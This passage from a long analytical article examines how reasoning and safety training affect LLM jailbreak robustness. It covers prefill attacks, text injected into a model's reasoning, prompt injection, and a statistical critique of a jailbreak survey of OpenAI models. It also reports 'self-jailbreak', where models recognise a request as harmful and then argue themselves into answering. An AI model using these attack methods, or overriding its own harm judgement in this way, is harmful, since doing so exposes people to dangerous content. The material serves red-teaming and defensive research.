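Safety training of this kind lowers the chance that a model opens with something other than a refusal, but hardly changes the chance that such a reply turns out harmful. Suppose a model opens this way 1% of the time, and 60% of those replies turn out harmful. Its ASR is 0.6%. An attack that guarantees a helpful opening raises the ASR to 60%. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the safety-trained models continue, the ASR similarly rose from near zero to over 50%.

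Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to the training examples. People almost never write example refusals that begin by helping and then stop. Training that scores a model's own replies doesn't fill the gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to penalise. The team got better results by adding examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the order of training made three models suppress unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly, on average, between positions 20 and 100 of the reply. Developers can therefore make refusals sturdier without reasoning, although reasoning is a more direct way to do it.

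### A refusal with reasoning

A reasoning model can identify the request, recall the relevant rule and reach a decision before it starts its reply. OpenAI published an example from o1, its first series of reasoning models, in which a user sent an encoded request for help hiding payments from the police. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, noted that the user was trying to trick it, checked the request against OpenAI's policy on helping people break the law, and concluded that it should refuse. It then did so in a single sentence.

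OpenAI taught o1 to do this with deliberative alignment, a method that Melody Guan and colleagues at the company introduced in December 2024. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. A reasoning model receives safety-related requests together with the text of the relevant policy, and writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by a reply. A judge model that can also see the policy filters out the poor examples.
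3. OpenAI removes the policy from the remaining examples and trains the model on them. The model now has to produce the same reasoning without the policy in front of it, so it learns what the policy contains.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the model's replies, which teaches the model to use its reasoning more effectively.

Before deliberative alignment, training methods used the policy only to label replies as good or bad. The model never saw the rules and had to infer them from large numbers of examples. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at avoiding harmful replies, and also more willing to answer harmless requests. But o1 differs from those models in many ways besides deliberative alignment, so the comparison can't show how much that training contributed.

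In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) said the models could reason about its safety policies "in context". It used deliberative alignment again for o3 and o4-mini in 2025. The safe-completion training it introduced with GPT-5 still requires a model to know the policy. OpenAI credits the robustness of GPT-6 Astra to newer techniques, so Astra's results are not good evidence for the 2024 method.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried a version of the method on six open-weight student models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Seven other models, the teachers, wrote the policy-based reasoning. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful replies. When they did, their internal states looked more like those of the original, untrained student, so the old behaviour had apparently survived the training.

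The students were also inconsistent. For many of the requests that drew a harmful reply, more than half of eight attempts were safe, so Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight replies and kept the one least like the original model. This cut the ASR by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered the models' scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test. OpenAI's own models are far more capable than these students and may retain less of their earlier behaviour.

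### The dispute over more reasoning

If reasoning helps a model apply a policy, more reasoning might help it apply the policy better. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by varying how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. They did not train the models against the attacks.

The clearest gains came on tasks with an unambiguous rule. In one, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. The ASR usually fell towards zero as the amount of reasoning grew. It also fell to zero in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page. The team also applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests, and the score for the worst tenth of the replies to each request improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

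Forty human red teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the team then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
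| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

One success in 11 attempts is an ASR of about 9% per attempt, and one in 22.6 is about 4%. The highest reasoning level therefore roughly halved the rate, so an attacker needs about twice as many attempts but can still succeed. With only 20 successes per level, that difference is barely larger than chance would explain. Results on the reused prompts show no real improvement after the third level, similar to the small gain from raising GPT-5.6 Terra's effort from low to high.

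More reasoning did not help when an attacker could exploit vagueness in the policy. An attacker model had up to 25 attempts to reword each harmful request, and it usually succeeded within a few, however much the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and the policy. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for information that also has legitimate uses, which OpenAI's policy may allow even though the judge counted it as harmful. This is a fair defence of the models, but it limits the result, because real safety policies have many borderline cases and a capable attacker will look for them.

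The team names four things a model needs to respond safely under attack. It must be able to tell instructions from other text, a policy must exist, the model must know the policy, and it must apply the policy correctly to unfamiliar cases. More reasoning helps only with the last.

More reasoning does not help in every case. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of replies with the longest reasoning than on typical replies. The team describes these as cases where the model got stuck in unproductive loops. It also found that attackers could sometimes succeed by persuading a model to reason less.

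Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models and capped their reasoning at between 100 and 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helped the models resist prompt injection and keep secrets that a developer had put in their instructions. Alibaba's QwQ 32B, for example, went from resisting about 35% of prompt injection attacks to about 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests, and Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of them at every length. These were plain requests without jailbreaks, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's gains against known jailbreaks.

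The two teams therefore agree on more than the title of the second paper implies. Their real disagreement is about what counts as a success for the attacker. OpenAI looked only at the final answer, which makes sense if the reasoning stays hidden. If an attacker can read the reasoning, harmful text there is as useful as harmful text in the answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues point out that each extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear. If every token carries a risk of at least p, then for reasoning of L tokens

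chance of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The real risk per token is not constant, and the measured effect was smaller. When the team judged the reasoning instead of the answer, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning got longer.

This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read all of its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning only partly protects commercial models. In a Gray Swan contest that the paper describes, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

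### How a model argues itself into complying

Reasoning can also make the final answer worse, as *When Models Outthink Their Safety* found when it tested Qwen3 on 2,000 jailbreak prompts. The same judge model scored the answers in both settings.

| Qwen3 size | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

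The rise for the 14B model is only slightly larger than its margin of error (about 2.9 percentage points), but the other two rises are clear. The largest model was the safest with thinking off but slightly less safe than the others with thinking on.

The researchers then split each model's reasoning into three stages: identifying a risk, analysing it and choosing a response. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning identified the request as harmful but then overrode that judgement. They call this self-jailbreak. In 57% to 59% of these cases, depending on the model, the reasoning treated adding a warning as enough to justify an answer. In another 37% to 41%, it relied on an imagined innocent motive, such as a student's curiosity. Errors in following a prompt's complicated logic accounted for at most about 5%.

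These models already recognise danger fairly well, but they don't reliably refuse once they have recognised it. A developer who saw only the harmful answers might miss this and train them to recognise danger better. The researchers instead tried to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal by rewriting only the analysis and the decision in the training examples. This cut Qwen3 32B's ASR on jailbreak prompts from 35.2% to 3.2% and left its score on a mathematics competition almost unchanged. However, the retrained model may also decline more harmless requests, which the main benchmarks would not show because they cover harmful answers and reasoning ability.

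Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for the same failure inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal state how likely the model is to refuse, and applied it at each point in the reasoning. In models that resisted attacks poorly, the estimate rose, levelled off about as high as in well-behaved models, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models that resisted attacks well had little or no drop.

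The probe's high readings may partly reflect the harmfulness of the subject rather than an intention to refuse, because Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones. If so, the plateau would show that the model recognizes harm, as in self-jailbreak, and the drop would show where that recognition stops affecting the output.

Yin and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing because it changed the models' behavior. They found a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to later text, that weakened refusal at the end of the reasoning. Disabling a small share of heads brought the ASR below 10%. But this late drop in refusal is unlikely to explain every failure. Yin and colleagues list a Qwen3 thinking model among those with little or no drop, while other researchers have found Qwen3 models easy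 to jailbreak with thinking on, though they may have tested different versions.

A model can also fail because someone else has written part of its reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted text into the reasoning of open-weight models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. When asked, most of the models could tell that a passage about an unrelated problem was unhelpful, but they often continued such a passage when it appeared in their own reasoning. Short passages misled larger models more than smaller ones, and the smallest DeepSeek model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest on the original questions.

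Yang, Lee and colleagues then used the same approach as an attack, placing a harmful request in the reasoning while the model worked on a harmless question. In all three families, the smallest model was the most robust. When they put almost the same text in the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek models resisted better than the smaller ones. Customers can't normally write into a commercial model's reasoning, but a model that searches the web or runs code while it reasons may take an attacker's text into its reasoning. The study did not test this on commercial models.

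### When the model decides

All of these accounts assume that the reasoning affects the outcome. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, questioned that assumption using four open-weight models: Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4 Reasoning and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They trained a probe on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, before the model had written anything meaningful, to predict whether it would refuse. Given one request the model went on to refuse and one it answered, the probe told them apart 84% to 95% of the time.

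They next tested how soon the outcome becomes fixed. They cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model produce eight final answers from each point. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures disagreement, from 0 when all the answers agree to 1 for an even split. After the first 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2, which is about what a steady split of 95 to 5 would give.

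Much of the apparent deliberation after that point had no effect. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning samples changed direction at least once, for example from leaning towards refusal to compliance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of these changes made no significant difference to the final answer. The answer may therefore already be settled when a model appears to be weighing both sides.

The results don't show that reasoning is useless for safety. Many requests are obviously harmful or harmless, so a model should be able to settle them early, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. The probe also made a fair number of mistakes, so the reasoning may still matter in harder cases. Even a decision that is fixed after the first 20% of the reasoning could depend heavily on that 20%. This would fit the finding that about 28 tokens of reasoning made GPT-6 Luna much harder to mislead, while longer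 reasoning has brought only small gains elsewhere.

The team's on/off test gave more discouraging results. It compared 32 replies to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, and the majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where thinking did change the outcome, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3, Olmo and Phi mostly became more willing to answer both kinds, and gpt-oss-20b became more willing to refuse both. In these models, thinking mainly changed the overall willingness to answer and did little to help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

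The same thing happened when Ri and colleagues added a short safety reminder to the start of the reasoning. The reminder lowered Qwen3 8B's ASR on difficult requests from 86.9% to 68.2%, but the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 13.5%. In *The Cost of Thinking*, a similar intervention on the same model had cut the ASR of one attack to zero. The later result is a better guide to what a developer could expect, because the test used harder requests and also measured how often the model refused harmless ones.

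### What reasoning needs in order to help

Reasoning should make a model more robust when the model has a policy that clearly settles the case and has been trained to act on that policy.

The first part is well supported. In its experiments, OpenAI found large gains where the rule was clear and none where an attacker could exploit a vague rule. The prompt injection results from open-weight models are consistent with this, since the developer's instructions in those tests specified exactly what the model should ignore.

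Support for the second part is mostly indirect. The self-jailbreak results show that a model can recognise harm and still answer, and that retraining the faulty steps helps. Only one of the four models in Ri and colleagues' on/off test refused more with thinking on, and it came from OpenAI, which developed deliberative alignment. The change from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 and the large gain for Grok 4.1 Fast also fit, but outsiders can't tell what Google and xAI changed in training.

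In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea, that extra computation helps mainly models whose training has already made them somewhat robust. They attacked models through images. More reasoning had helped little against such attacks in OpenAI's test, where the success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level. They compared three related models with different amounts of training on attacked images, and explicitly instructed each to ignore the text in an image. The instruction did not protect the model without such training, but it made the most heavily trained one much harder to attack. In a separate test, a model built on gpt-oss-20b gained little from longer reasoning until the team strengthened the part that processes images. These results support the second condition, although an altered image is a very different attack from a persuasive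 message.

Some results count against it. The published training set STAR-1 contains 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, so it should satisfy both conditions. In Ri and colleagues' tests, training on it lowered Qwen3 8B's ASR from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 45.5%. On gpt-oss-20b, it raised the ASR from 26.5% to 71.7%, perhaps because it disrupted OpenAI's earlier safety training. Wu, Xiang and colleagues, whose experiment included models trained on STAR-1, reported no clear gain from longer reasoning on harmful requests for any model they tested. Policy-based reasoning is evidently not enough by itself, though a thousand examples may be too few, and this training lacks the reinforcement learning step that OpenAI uses.

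For a direct test, researchers would give policy-based safety training to only one of two copies of a model, then attack both with reasoning on and off. They would also need to include harmless requests, to see whether any increase in refusals came from better judgment or greater caution. OpenAI, Google and xAI are well placed to run this test because they can hold everything else in training constant.

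## The survey that found a robust group and a fragile group

In an April 2026 survey of ten OpenAI models, six never gave way to a particular jailbreak and four sometimes did. The results show a real difference between the strongest and weakest models, but not the sharp divide into two groups that the survey appeared to find. The grouping also closely matches whether each model reasons by default, which the survey did not examine.

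### One attack on ten models

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026), written for the security company Adversa AI, introduced the jailbreak and reported the survey. The jailbreak is a static, single-message attack that embeds a harmful request in an abstract pattern for the model to complete. Polyakov and Kuznetsov developed it on gpt-5.4 and then made 1,699 attempts on the ten models, using five harmful requests.

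A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, scored each reply from 0 for a complete refusal to 4 for a fully detailed harmful answer. An attempt counted as a success if the reply scored at least 2 and the judge also marked it as containing harmful content. The success counts below are calculated from the published rates and attempt totals.

| Model | Successes | ASR per attempt | 95% Wilson interval | Requests broken, out of five |
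|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 23 in 154 | 14.9% | 10.2% to 21.4% | 5 |
| gpt-4o | 23 in 161 | 14.3% | 9.7% to 20.5% | 5 |
| gpt-5.1 | 7 in 167 | 4.2% | 2.0% to 8.4% | 3 |
| gpt-5.4 | 3 in 172 | 1.7% | 0.6% to 5.0% | 3 |
| gpt-5.2 | 0 in 170 | 0% | 0% to 2.2% | 0 |
| gpt-5, gpt-5-mini, gpt-5-pro, gpt-5.2-pro and gpt-5.4-pro | 0 in 175 each | 0% | 0% to 2.1% | 0 |

Polyakov and Kuznetsov call the first four models fragile and the other six robust. Every pro variant was robust, so they think OpenAI probably gives these models extra safety hardening. They conclude that size does not predict robustness, because gpt-5-mini, the smallest model, was robust while gpt-5.4, which they describe as the largest standard model, was fragile. They also infer that safety training has gradually improved, because the newer fragile models failed less often than the older ones.

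### Where gpt-5.4 belongs

The weakest part of the split is the placing of gpt-5.4. It failed three times in 172 attempts, while gpt-5.4-pro did not fail in 175. Suppose the two were equally vulnerable. They faced almost the same number of attacks, so each of the three successes was about equally likely to fall on either model. The chance that all three would fall on gpt-5.4 is then about one in eight. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gives the precise figure:

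p = (172 × 171 × 170) ÷ (347 × 346 × 345) ≈ 0.12

Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance. Someone who has no reason to expect the pro variant to do better should also count the opposite outcome, in which all three successes fall on gpt-5.4-pro, and this raises the probability to about one in four.

The evidence against gpt-5.1 is stronger. Seven of 167 attempts succeeded against it, compared with none of 175 against gpt-5, which gives a p of about 0.006. But gpt-5.4 also isn't clearly different from gpt-5.1 (p is about 0.2), so on these data it could belong with the models on either side of it.

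Polyakov and Kuznetsov write that there are "no intermediate cases" between robust and fragile models, but their definition doesn't allow any. They count a model as robust only if no attempt succeeded and the upper end of its interval is at most 2.2%, so a single success would have made any of the six robust models fragile. The widest gap in the results, ten percentage points, is between gpt-4o and gpt-5.1, both of which they call fragile.

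Pooling the models gives a better case for their view. The six robust models together withstood all 1,045 attempts, so three successes in 172 attempts against gpt-5.4 would be surprising if it were equally robust (p is about 0.003). This figure overstates the evidence, because the comparison models were chosen for having scored zero. Still, gpt-5.4 is probably a little more vulnerable to this attack than the robust models are on average.

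These calculations treat every attempt as independent, although all the attempts came from five requests. Counting requests is more cautious. By that count, the difference between a model that failed on three of the five requests and one that failed on none could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17). Only gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o, which failed on all five, differ clearly from the robust models (p is about 0.008).

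Judge errors probably don't explain gpt-5.4's three failures. The same judge found no successes in 1,045 attempts on the robust models, so it rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a harmful answer. It could still misjudge vague or partial answers, and Polyakov and Kuznetsov did not check its verdicts against a second judge or a person.

### What 175 failed attempts can show

A sample of 175 attempts can't establish Polyakov and Kuznetsov's claim that the resistance of the six robust models is "absolute rather than statistical". A model with a true ASR of 1% would have a 17% chance of producing no successes in 175 attempts, and one with a true ASR of 0.5% would have a 42% chance. An attacker who made 500 independent attempts on the model with a 1% ASR would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

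This also explains how models with a smooth range of low attack success rates can look like a separate group. Many models with true rates below 1% will score zero in a test of this size, even if some are several times as vulnerable as others. Those that fail once or twice by chance then look like a different kind of model.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov's description of individual requests as either highly vulnerable or completely resistant has a similar problem. They tested gpt-5.4 on 20 requests from HarmBench, making ten attempts on each. Eight requests never succeeded, but the other 12 had success rates spread between 10% and 100%, including four at 10%. A request that failed all ten times could still have a true success rate of up to 28%.

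The six zeros are still good evidence that these models strongly resist this attack. Pooling the six models' results suggests that their average true success rate is probably below 0.4%. But Polyakov and Kuznetsov refined the attack only on gpt-5.4, and they acknowledge that the best version may differ between models. An attacker targeting gpt-5 would refine the attack on gpt-5, and the survey didn't measure how well that would work.

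FAR.AI's tests also divided models into two camps, but that was a split between vendors, whereas all ten models here come from OpenAI.

### The same model at 1.7%, 24% and 100%

Elsewhere in the same paper, gpt-5.4 looks far more vulnerable. On the 20 HarmBench requests, 48 of 200 attempts succeeded, an ASR of 24.0%. While developing the attack on five requests, Polyakov and Kuznetsov found a version that worked in all 50 attempts. HarmBench requests sent once each without the attack never succeeded.

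The paper says both the HarmBench test and the ten-model survey used the best configuration of the attack, but does not explain why the rate fell from 24.0% to 1.7%. The difference is much too large to be due to chance.

The survey may have included weaker versions of the attack. Polyakov and Kuznetsov first say they used the best configuration, but they later describe the per-request results as covering "all technique variants". If weaker versions were included, they must have made up nearly all of the attempts. A version that always worked on gpt-5.4 could account for at most three of the 172 attempts, and one that worked 24% of the time would produce three successes in about 13 attempts.

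The choice of requests could also have lowered the rate. In the HarmBench test, attacks on gpt-5.4 succeeded 75% of the time for harassment and about 2% for violence. A survey using only the eight requests that never succeeded might have put gpt-5.4 in the robust group.

Whichever explanation is right, the 1.7% figure does not measure gpt-5.4's general vulnerability to this attack. The other nine models may have similar gaps, but Polyakov and Kuznetsov ran the HarmBench test only on gpt-5.4, so the paper doesn't show whether gpt-5 or gpt-5-mini would also have failed on some of those requests.

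### Whether pro variants are hardened

Polyakov and Kuznetsov suggest that pro variants may get longer preference training, additional safety training or a different architecture. OpenAI's descriptions point to extra computation instead. Like the GPT-5 pro version, GPT-5.5 Pro runs extra computation in parallel, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes it as "the same underlying model" as GPT-5.5. For gpt-5.4-pro, OpenAI says only that it "uses more compute to think harder". In the GPT-5.6 generation, customers no longer choose a separate pro model but keep the same model and turn on pro mode, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*.

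OpenAI has not described the training of gpt-5.2-pro and gpt-5.4-pro in as much detail, so they could have received extra hardening. That would make them an odd exception, though, given what OpenAI says about the versions before and after them.

The survey contains little evidence that pro variants are more robust than standard models. Each of the three has a standard counterpart among the ten models, and two of those counterparts, gpt-5 and gpt-5.2, also scored zero. The only evidence for a pro advantage is therefore the three successful jailbreaks of gpt-5.4. Across all three pairs, jailbreaks succeeded in three of 517 attempts on the standard models and none of 525 on the pro variants, and p is again about 0.12.

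Extra computation could improve robustness without new safety training. Suppose a pro model wrote five independent answers and returned one from the majority, whether harmful or harmless. If each answer had a 10% chance of being harmful, the final answer would be harmful only 0.9% of the time. If each had a 60% chance, the final answer would be harmful 68% of the time. This method would therefore make a model safer against an attack it usually refuses, but slightly less safe against one it usually complies with.

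OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but it tests Pro separately where it thinks the Pro setting could materially change the risks. A pro variant may therefore differ in robustness from its standard model even with the same weights.

### Which models reason by default

An explanation based on which models reason by default fits the results better than pro hardening does. The models that reason by default all scored zero, and most of the others did not. Polyakov and Kuznetsov do not discuss this explanation, which is an inference from OpenAI's model documentation.

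Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type* states that gpt-5.1 defaults to no reasoning. Earlier reasoning models default to medium effort and don't support "none", and gpt-5-pro supports only high effort. OpenAI also set the default to "none" for gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4. Their pro versions always reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Pro* lists medium as the lowest setting for gpt-5.2-pro, and gpt-5.4-pro has the same minimum. gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o are not reasoning models.

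| Model | Reasoning if the tester changes nothing | ASR per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | None | 14.9% |
| gpt-4o | None | 14.3% |
| gpt-5.1 | None | 4.2% |
| gpt-5.4 | None | 1.7% |
| gpt-5.2 | None | 0% |
| gpt-5 | Medium | 0% |
| gpt-5-mini | Medium | 0% |
| gpt-5-pro | High | 0% |
| gpt-5.2-pro | Medium or higher | 0% |
| gpt-5.4-pro | Medium | 0% |

The rule that models are robust if they reason by default classifies nine of the ten correctly, all but gpt-5.2. The rule that only pro variants are robust classifies seven correctly. The evidence for the first rule is suggestive at best because there are so few models and many are closely related, and especially because the rule was derived from these same results.

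Polyakov and Kuznetsov don't report a reasoning setting for any model. If they had turned reasoning on in gpt-5.1, gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4, the explanation would fail, but another of their experiments makes that less likely. They tested the attack on gpt-5.4 at five temperatures from 0 to 1 and found success rates between 46% and 56%, with no clear trend. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5.4 accepts a temperature setting only at effort "none" and otherwise returns an error. Reasoning was therefore almost certainly off in that experiment, and probably off in the survey too, unless they changed the setting in between.

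OpenAI's own tests with known jailbreaks also fit this explanation. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI compared two models that reason with two that do not. Subtracting its safety scores from 100% gives these shares of unsafe replies:

| Subject of the attack | GPT-4o, no reasoning | gpt-5-main, no reasoning | o3, reasoning | gpt-5-thinking, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.3% | 6.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
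| Violence | 4.5% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

These rates changed by at most one percentage point between generations. They were 1.4 to 6.1 points lower for the reasoning models than for their non-reasoning counterparts (o3 compared with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking with gpt-5-main). The models in each pair also have different weights, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. In the survey, gpt-5 corresponds to gpt-5-thinking, the version OpenAI sells through its API, and gpt-4o is one of the two models that failed most often.

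The exception, gpt-5.2, may have scored zero in 170 attempts by chance. A model exactly as vulnerable as gpt-5.4 would have about a 5% chance of doing so, and a model with a true ASR of 1% would have an 18% chance. It is also possible that OpenAI trained gpt-5.2 to refuse better even without reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a large gain in robustness from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking and a smaller gain from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. However, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant. Neither of these GPT-5.2 versions is necessarily the same as gpt-5.2 with reasoning off.

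If reasoning is the main cause, the other two conclusions in the survey also need revising. Comparing gpt-5-mini with gpt-5.4 is weak evidence about the effect of size, because only the smaller model reasons by default. The survey's best size comparison is between gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini, which both reason, but it can't show which is more robust because both scored zero.

Progress between generations is easier to see among the models that do not reason by default, where rates fell from about 14% or 15% for the two oldest to 4.2% or less for the three newest. The drop from gpt-4o to gpt-5.1 is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.002), though the differences among the newest three might be. The trend is harder to see across all the standard models in order of release, because gpt-5 scored 0%, gpt-5.1 4.2%, gpt-5.2 0% and gpt-5.4 1.7%.

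Reasoning helped Grok 4.1 Fast resist jailbreaks but mostly made Qwen3 more vulnerable. OpenAI's models should be among those that reasoning helps most, because they are trained to apply safety policies.

The explanation matters to customers because defaults change. Willison (2025) reported in *Introducing GPT-5.1 for developers* that OpenAI had made "none" the default reasoning effort with that release. A company that moved from gpt-5 to gpt-5.1 without changing its settings would have switched reasoning off, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI later returned to medium effort, which its *Reasoning models* gives as the default for gpt-5.5. GPT-5.6 has the same default.

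### Zeros that may not be refusals

The testing software could also have produced some of the zeros. The five models that always reason received exactly 175 attempts each, or 35 per request if the attempts were split evenly. The other five received between 154 and 172. Polyakov and Kuznetsov do not explain the difference or say how they handled errors. The difference may be harmless, but it is worth checking because it divides the models into the same two groups as their reasoning defaults.

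One possible cause is the temperature setting. The attack's best configuration sets a temperature, and according to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini return an error if a request includes one. If the survey software sent the same settings to every model and recorded errors as failed attacks, those two models would have scored zero without processing the request. Requests to gpt-5.2-pro and gpt-5.4-pro could also have produced errors, because those models work only through OpenAI's newer Responses interface and can take several minutes to answer.

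A low output limit could have the same effect, because a reasoning model can use up its tokens before it writes any visible answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when developers start using these models. Polyakov and Kuznetsov don't report the limit they used.

OpenAI's filters may also have blocked some attempts. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk and returns an error to organisations that repeatedly reach high risk levels. An overnight run of harmful requests could well trigger these errors, which would not be trained refusals. The checks also cover gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.4, so they can't explain the split unless they worked differently across models.

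Nothing in the paper shows that any of these errors occurred. Polyakov and Kuznetsov could rule them out by publishing the raw replies, since a written refusal looks different from an error or an empty response. A new test could also include harmless requests in the same pattern. If gpt-5 answered those normally, that would show the software was reaching the model.

### An experiment that would decide

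The most direct test would be to run gpt-5.1, gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4 with reasoning off and then at medium or high effort, using the same attack, requests and judge. If reasoning explains the split, gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.4 should fail much less often with it on. If pro variants have additional safety training, gpt-5.4 should remain vulnerable at high effort while gpt-5.4-pro resists at the same effort.

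The HarmBench version of the test starts from an ASR of 24%, so it would need about 160 attempts per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half. The survey version starts from 1.7% and would need about 2,700 attempts per setting. In either case, the attempts should cover many different requests.

On GPT-5.6, researchers could also separate the effect of reasoning from that of pro mode by comparing standard and pro mode at the same effort, then changing the effort within each mode. They would first need an attack that sometimes works on the model, and they would have to record filter blocks separately.

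A replication might not reproduce the original rates. Polyakov and Kuznetsov told OpenAI about the attack before publishing it, so OpenAI may since have added protections against it. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 this month, outside researchers will also be unable to repeat that part of the survey.

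## Safety training, filters and willingness to answer

Two models that reason equally well can differ in how well they resist attack. The developer may have put more work into protecting one, attached filters to only one, or trained one to refuse fewer requests. These explanations overlap, since building a filter is also safety work, but they predict different test results.

### Effort spent on safety

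A developer can look for attacks that work on a model, train the model to resist them and retest it before release. If this work explains most of the differences in robustness between models, robustness should improve where a company has invested in it and stay flat elsewhere, even as models become more capable.

Xander Davies leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the major developers' models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described two models released six months apart. The red team found a universal jailbreak for the older one in about ten minutes but needed more than seven hours for the newer one. The team has jailbroken every model it has tried.

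UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the same figures and more detail on the testing. Both tests concerned biological misuse. For the older model, the tester only had to find and apply a public attack, while the newer model required a new one. Some of the roughly 40-fold increase may therefore mean only that the newer model's developer had blocked the attacks that were public at the time. The UK government described the increase as a change "between model generations" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but AISI does not name the two systems, which may come from different companies.

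Davies attributes the progress to the companies' investment rather than to smarter models. AISI and Gray Swan ran a contest in which people attacked AI agents in a range of situations. AISI compared each model's robustness in the contest with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31), with more capable models doing slightly better on average.

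A weak link between capability and robustness doesn't prove that effort explains the differences in robustness. AISI did not compare robustness with a measure of effort, such as money or staff time, and based its conclusion partly on its experience of working with developers. Other results are consistent with that conclusion, though. In July 2026, the security company F5 Labs (2026) found that the latest flagship models had fairly similar average performance, between roughly 38% and 53%, but their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

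UK AISI had not listed a second trends report by late October 2026, but its newer tests suggest that a determined expert can still jailbreak a model in hours rather than weeks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These tests concerned cybersecurity, so their results aren't a continuation of the biology figures. Because attackers have also improved, a similar number of hours could now reflect a stronger defence. In February 2026, for example, AISI announced an automated method for breaking the best-defended systems.

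### Training against an automated attacker

One way for a developer to spend more on safety is to have a model generate the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack others, mainly through prompt injection. The training works like this:

1. OpenAI sets up a realistic task and specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file or the body of an email.
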